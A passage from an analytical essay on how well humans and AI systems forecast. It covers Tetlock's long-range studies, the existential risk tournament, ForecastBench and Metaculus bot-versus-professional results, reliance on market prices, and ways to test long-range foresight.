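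The rest was harder because forecasters had to distinguish the countries that went on to test a weapon from those that only seemed likely to. The specialists put Iraq at 37%, well below Pakistan, while the generalists gave the two nearly the same figure. Tetlock and colleagues report that the specialists still outperformed the generalists when the hard cases were limited to the three countries that tested weapons, or to those three plus Iran.

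But all the events in the nuclear data come from those three countries, and India's tests came just before Pakistan's, so the two weren't independent. The size of the specialists' lead also depends on which countries happened to acquire weapons. If Iran had acquired a bomb, the lead would have grown slightly, because the specialists had rated that a little more likely than the generalists had. If weapons had then spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the lead would have shrunk.

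A good forecasting record can depend on whether a single unlikely event happens. In 1997 the specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, and the generalists gave it 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. One war in that decade would have reversed the result, with average Brier scores (where lower is better) of 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the generalists. Tetlock and colleagues can't tell whether the specialists judged the risk correctly or everyone was lucky. They call the period placid and the questions easy, and warn against sweeping conclusions. Their study does refute the claim that nobody can forecast politics decades ahead at all.

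### The existential risk tournament

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some with dates as late as 2100. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how the participants did.

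They badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

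*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier miss of this kind. In an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, both AI researchers and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the researchers had adjusted, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

The tournament's participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. A port that relied on these forecasts in 2022 might have built hydrogen tanks for ships too early and prepared for automation too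 late.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's and may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

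Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially from AI, and that four months of discussion barely moved either side. The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views about the distant future to trust, but accuracy on the 38 questions about 2024 had almost no correlation with people's estimates of any long-run risk.

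This result shows only that the most and least accurate short-term forecasters held similar views about 2100. Nobody yet knows whose views are right, so it doesn't show that good short-term forecasters are bad at long-term forecasting. Thirty-eight questions are also a small sample for ranking individuals, especially when several depend on the same thing, such as the speed of AI progress.

In 2023 the newsletter Predictions argued that the tournament's long-range forecasts were more like opinion polls than predictions. Because the outcomes were decades away, the organisers had scored some forecasts by how well people predicted other participants' answers. That method rewards knowing what a group believes, even if the group is wrong. The next set of questions can be scored in 2030, when the institute can compare accuracy over three years with accuracy over eight.

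### How fast accuracy fades

Forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they look, but at very different rates. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, where most questions ran for less than six months, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters were roughly as accurate a year ahead as they were four months ahead, according to an unpublished chart that Open Philanthropy reproduces. In Tetlock's long-range study, border forecasts were markedly worse at 25 years than at five, while the specialists' nuclear forecasts barely worsened.

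The accuracy of technology forecasts also varies by subject. Kott and Perconti cite Richard Albright's review of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes such differences to causal regularity, his term for how consistently the same causes produce the same result. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Borders change for many unrelated reasons, and few people can know the local politics of Sudan, Spain and Kazakhstan equally well. On this view, expertise helps most when causes are moderately regular, because everybody gets the answer right when they are very regular and nobody does when they are very irregular. The explanation fits the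 results, but Treisman proposed it after seeing them, so it needs to be tested on new forecasts.

A question can even be easier to forecast over 25 years than over a short period, because the forecaster doesn't have to predict the exact year. Treisman's example is the effect of economic development on democracy, which is easier to predict over the long run than the short run. Similarly, Gardner and Tetlock note that analysts had known for years about the pressures that could cause unrest in Tunisia and Egypt, but could not say when it would break out.

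Large totals can also be fairly predictable. Muehlhauser's review includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, and a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by the same year. The actual figures were about 6.1 billion and 370. Muehlhauser chose these forecasts as examples of clear wording, so they don't show how often such forecasts succeed. A digital mind could not have done much better on these two, since both errors were under 5%.

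Planners most need to forecast what will happen if they take a particular action, but this record includes almost no forecasts of that kind. Poast gives the example of John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale war if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, so nobody can judge whether the prediction was right.

How far ahead the forecasts that researchers can score remain useful depends on what they predict. A port planner might reasonably trust a 25-year forecast of population but distrust a five-year forecast of a neighbour's borders, so the age of the port's plan matters less than which forecast it relies on.

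## AI forecasters against the best human forecasters

A digital mind can't do much better than people on questions where people's forecasts are already close to the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor think many geopolitical questions are like this. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools.

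Narayanan and Kapoor argue that geopolitics has high irreducible error, which even the best possible forecaster can't avoid, and that trained forecasters are already near that limit. They think few real-world tasks expose human limits as badly as chess, where machines pulled far ahead of people because the game rewards fast calculation. They concede that their prediction is hard to make precise, because people have minor, well-known faults, such as overconfidence, and it is unclear whether an AI system that won only by avoiding these would count as meaningfully better.

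The best human forecasters were once clearly ahead of the best AI systems, but by the end of 2026 the two main tests no longer showed a clear difference between them.

### ForecastBench

A model may appear to forecast well because it saw the answer in training. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *ForecastBench* by asking only about events that had not happened yet. Every two weeks, AI systems answer a new set of questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from public statistics. One example is whether there will be more riots than usual in the Philippines. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

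The human scores come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 questions. Each started with 20 questions alone, and about halfway through, they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. An average of eight people forecast each question, and the benchmark uses their median forecast. In the first results, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better). The median forecast of 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best AI system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

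AI systems have answered new questions since then, but the superforecasters have not, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, adjusts for difficulty when comparing them. On market questions, it subtracts the market's error from the forecaster's, so a forecaster who scores 0.10 where the market scored 0.12 ranks above one who scores 0.07 where the market scored 0.08. On dataset questions, it estimates difficulty from how well other forecasters did. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger note in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so comparing them relied entirely on other models to connect the two sets of questions.

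In October 2025, superforecasters still led GPT-4.5 by 0.081 to 0.101 on the adjusted score, and Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up around November 2026. Kučinskas and colleagues later projected that it would do so in the spring of 2027. In July 2026, earlier than either projected date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

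"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It mainly objected that improving AI systems are being compared with a single set of two-year-old forecasts from people who worked "largely alone". That description leaves out the group stage, but the superforecasters did have little time and could not revise their forecasts as news came in. According to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment assigns at least 16 superforecasters to even a basic client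 commission, and they can keep updating their forecasts. The company adds that AI developers now know what kinds of dataset questions to expect, which the superforecasters did not.

Good Judgment also thinks many of the questions, including some market questions, are too easy to answer from databases. One market question asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Many entries also compete at once, and a survey respondent quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that with enough attempts, some system would eventually beat the human score by chance.

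New human forecasts would address some of these complaints. The institute planned a round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but does not appear to have published any results from that round by early December.

### Borrowing the market's forecast

The most important objection for long-term planning is that AI forecasters may be copying market prices, which a planner choosing a port site for 2062 would not have. Entrants on the main leaderboard can see a recent market price for each market question, and a price of 36 cents on a contract that pays a dollar is in effect a 36% forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

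Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison was slightly harsh because the price in the prompt was about ten days older and less accurate. But most entries on the published leaderboard also scored no better than they would have by submitting that older price.

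On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the benchmark's own simple models scored 51.5 on market questions without the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. On the 57 of their market questions that had closed by August 2026, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and some used them, so both sides started from the market's forecast. Unlike most other entries, both seem to have improved on it.

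The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep it from using later information. Good Judgment reports that the system only matched the market, and that it described relying heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast can't show that 100% confidence was justified.

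### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting website Metaculus tests this more directly by giving AI programs ("bots") and professional forecasters the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus then formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, and combined each team's forecasts into a single forecast per question.

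On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. If the bots gave a 50% chance to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 61%, the bots score about −20. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
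|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much 93.5% of the time. The large human lead of mid-2025 has gone, but the last interval in the table, calculated from that p-value, is consistent with either team being about six points better. That is roughly the difference between forecasting 53% and 50% for something that happens.

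Individual professionals have kept more of their lead over the bots than the professionals' team has. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Since the teams were nearly level in both seasons, the bots seem to have gained more than the professionals from combining their forecasts. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, because most were much weaker than the top ten.

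Results from Metaculus's open tournaments depend on which bot and which people one compares. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a simple bot built by Metaculus came 33rd of 1,130 forecasters in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. A more elaborate bot from the company Preseen came third.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains why he changed his mind. He now thinks judgement matters less than he had supposed, because people often use it in place of research they have no time to do. An AI system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the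 Ethiopian election board's documents. The system still makes mistakes with probability and sometimes misses connections that other forecasters would see.

### How much room is left

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a draw if people and AI systems had both reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. A draw would also occur for a season or two if AI systems were about to overtake people and keep improving.

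Some evidence that forecasting accuracy has a nearby limit comes from a 2010 paper by Goel, Reeves and colleagues. *Prediction Without Markets* compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sports and film results, and found the markets only slightly more accurate. A Messy Matters summary of the same name, by one of the researchers, puts the Las Vegas football market's advantage at only 3% over a simple model that used little more than which team was at home and how often each had been winning. Daniel Reeves now argues that AI forecasters may level off near the human standard for the same reason.

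The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). He points out that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which leaves little room for better forecasting. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing one. In those games, the typical error was 15.1 points for a model that used only which team was at home, 13.5 for one that also used the teams' records, and 13.0 for the best market, so the market still added much less than the records did.

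Alexander's other evidence is that Metaculus professionals beat a forecaster who always says 50% by 0.13 on the Brier score, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets. This shows that world events are easier to predict than football, perhaps because some questions have obvious answers, such as his example of whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. It doesn't show how much better than the professionals anyone could be.

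He then estimates the limit by analogy. He imagines a market in which very good human forecasters have set the price at 50%, and asks what probability the best possible AI system would give, on average, to events that later happen. His answers are 54%, 56% and 62%, depending on the analogy.

These averages make the improvement look smaller than it is, because they include forecasts that the system moved in the wrong direction. Suppose the system raises half of the 50% forecasts by an amount *d* and lowers the other half by *d*, and its new probabilities are accurate. Its average forecast for events that happen is 0.5 + 2*d*², and its Brier score is 0.25 − *d*². An average of 54% requires a *d* of 0.14, so the system would be forecasting 64% or 36%.

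| Alexander's analogy for the AI system's lead over the best people | Average forecast for events that happen | What the system would say | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets' lead over simple models | 54% | 64% or 36% | 8% |
| The lead of Samotsvety, a top forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters | 56% | 67% or 33% | 12% |
| The best chess programs' lead over the best players | 62% | 74% or 26% | 24% |

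The arithmetic behind the 54% is correct. In the markets that Goel and colleagues studied, the typical error was 3% lower than a simple model's for football and 6% lower for films, which makes the squared error 6% to 12% lower. By the formula above, that gives an average forecast of 53% to 56%. But there is no particular reason to expect an AI system's lead over people to equal a market's lead over a simple model.

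The other analogies are weaker. The Samotsvety estimate uses the team's own account of its record, which Alexander calls generous. The chess estimate assumes that people fall as far short of perfection in forecasting as in chess. But chess involves no luck, so it can't show how much forecasting error is irreducible, which is the point in dispute. Alexander admits he did some of the conversions between scales roughly and with AI help. He still thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters.

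Direct comparisons with real markets suggest that forecasters can be somewhat more accurate than market prices. The superforecasters' error on ForecastBench's market questions was 17% lower than the market's, although the confidence interval runs from about 2% to 35%. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that on the day before the election, superforecasters scored 0.086, 15% lower than the 0.101 scored by the prediction market Polymarket. But it covers only 16 races, and one national swing could have affected them all. Both markets may also have been weaker than the one Alexander imagines.

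Trading profits also suggest that forecasters can improve on prediction market prices. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a startup founder says his AI system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. Profits like that would be very hard to make if prices already reflected everything anyone could know. But founders of losing systems have less reason to talk about their results, so the profits would be better evidence if we could see the results of everyone who tried.

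On most questions, forecasters have less room to improve on the market price than they would if it were 50%. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Across all the resolved market questions, the price on the due date had a Brier score of 0.077, so even perfect foresight, which scores 0, could have improved on it by only 0.077.

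Better probabilities may not change a decision either. In the earlier container port example, reserving the land was the best choice if the chance of success was anywhere between 12.5% and 75%. If the market forecast was 50%, none of the forecasts in the table would change what the planner did. Alexander expects larger gains from AI systems that notice risks nobody has asked about. AI systems may still be weak at this. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems that wrote forecasting questions assumed that nonexistent data was available and missed the political context.

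### From weeks to decades

All of these results come from short forecasts. Metaculus tournament questions close during the season, so the longest forecast in spring 2026 covered less than five months. Karger and colleagues asked for dataset forecasts over eight periods, from seven days to ten years, but their published comparison with people includes only forecasts of up to 180 days. The superforecasters' three-year forecasts can be checked in July 2027, the five-year ones in 2029 and the ten-year ones in 2034.

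Some market questions run for longer, but the ones that have already closed are not typical. The question about a Mars landing by 2030 could resolve yes as soon as a landing happens, but it can't resolve no until the deadline. A forecaster who tends to expect dramatic events could therefore look better on the early results than on the full set.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of crowd forecasts made hours to years ahead on about a million resolved questions. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some important areas. But forecasters can match these frequencies without knowing which events are more likely. If 12% of countries get nuclear weapons, someone who gives every country a 12% chance would do well by this measure, even if they couldn't tell whether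 Pakistan or Sweden was more likely to get them.

Two forecasters can also look equal over a month and differ greatly over fifty years. In the earlier example, a port's traffic grows at a steady underlying rate, with random swings of about 10% a year. If one forecaster knows that rate and another is wrong by one percentage point, a tester would need about 1,600/*n* independent questions, each looking *n* years ahead, to tell them apart with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors).

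| Distance of the forecasts | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| One month | 19,200 |
| One year | 1,600 |
| Ten years | 160 |
| Fifty years | 32 |

A season with about a hundred questions would almost certainly show these two as equal, even though one of them is much better at predicting the port's size in fifty years. If the world behaves as Barak and Edelman expect, a clear lead in one-month forecasts can instead disappear when the forecasts cover a decade. Parity today is therefore consistent with AI systems having a large long-range advantage, a large disadvantage, or no difference from humans.

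The bots' present strengths may not carry over to long-range forecasts. Reading every relevant document helps when one of them contains the answer, such as newly published election results, but no document yet contains the shipping statistics for 2062. Developers can also compare versions of a bot every few months and keep the best one, but they would have to wait 25 years to do this with 25-year forecasts. People's long-range advantage is just as unproven. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, statistically combined forecasts from teams beat a prediction market by the most at the start of long-running questions. That suggests good forecasters have more to add when the outcome is further away, but the study compared people with a market, not with AI.

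### Tests of long-range foresight

The most direct test is to plot by how much each forecaster beats a simple rule, such as predicting no change, at each time horizon. ForecastBench is already collecting the forecasts for this, because its forecasters answer each dataset question at all eight horizons. Barak and Edelman's argument would gain support if AI systems led the superforecasters at 30 days but only matched them at three years, and would lose support if the lead grew.

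The AI systems that answered alongside the superforecasters in 2024 are already obsolete, and the ten-year forecasts of the 2026 systems can't be scored until 2036. Dataset questions mostly ask whether a known quantity will rise, so a high score after ten years would show skill at predicting trends but not an ability to foresee something like the shipping container.

Consistency checks can test long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. If a system gives a 60% chance that a port's traffic will double by 2050 and a 50% chance that a rival will close, it can't consistently give more than a 50% chance to both happening. In 2024, Karger and colleagues asked AI systems for the probabilities of such combinations, and the systems did badly. The best scored 0.130, where lower is better, while multiplying the superforecasters' separate forecasts together, as if the events were unrelated,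 scored 0.076. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr ran other checks on GPT-4 and found that it predicted some sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible.

Those models are old, and de Neufville reports that current systems handle probability much better, though not perfectly. If a forecaster's answers are inconsistent, at least one must be wrong, but consistency is only weak evidence of accuracy. Someone could give every event a 50% chance, and any two unrelated events a 25% chance of both happening, without ever contradicting themselves.

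A third approach is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date, then test it on later historical events, so that it has no hindsight. The Financial Times's interest-rate test works on a similar principle over a much shorter period. The main danger is leakage, in which information from after the chosen date gets into the training data. Karger and colleagues warn that developers' stated cutoff dates may be inaccurate and that later stages of training can add newer facts. A modern preface to an old book could also add newer facts to historical text.

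The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Asking a model trained on text up to 1950 whether ships will carry cargo in standard steel boxes gives it the idea, and thinking of the idea is the hardest part of the forecast. Testers could avoid this by using questions people wrote at the time. For example, they could give Tetlock's 1997 questions about nuclear weapons and borders to a model trained on text up to that year, then compare its 25-year forecasts directly with the specialists' forecasts.

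Even in a clean test of this kind, a poor result might come from a weak model rather than an unpredictable world, because much less text survives from before 1950 than developers use to train today's models. A good result would be more informative, but questions about the same 25 years are not independent, so testers would have to repeat the exercise with models trained on text up to many different dates.
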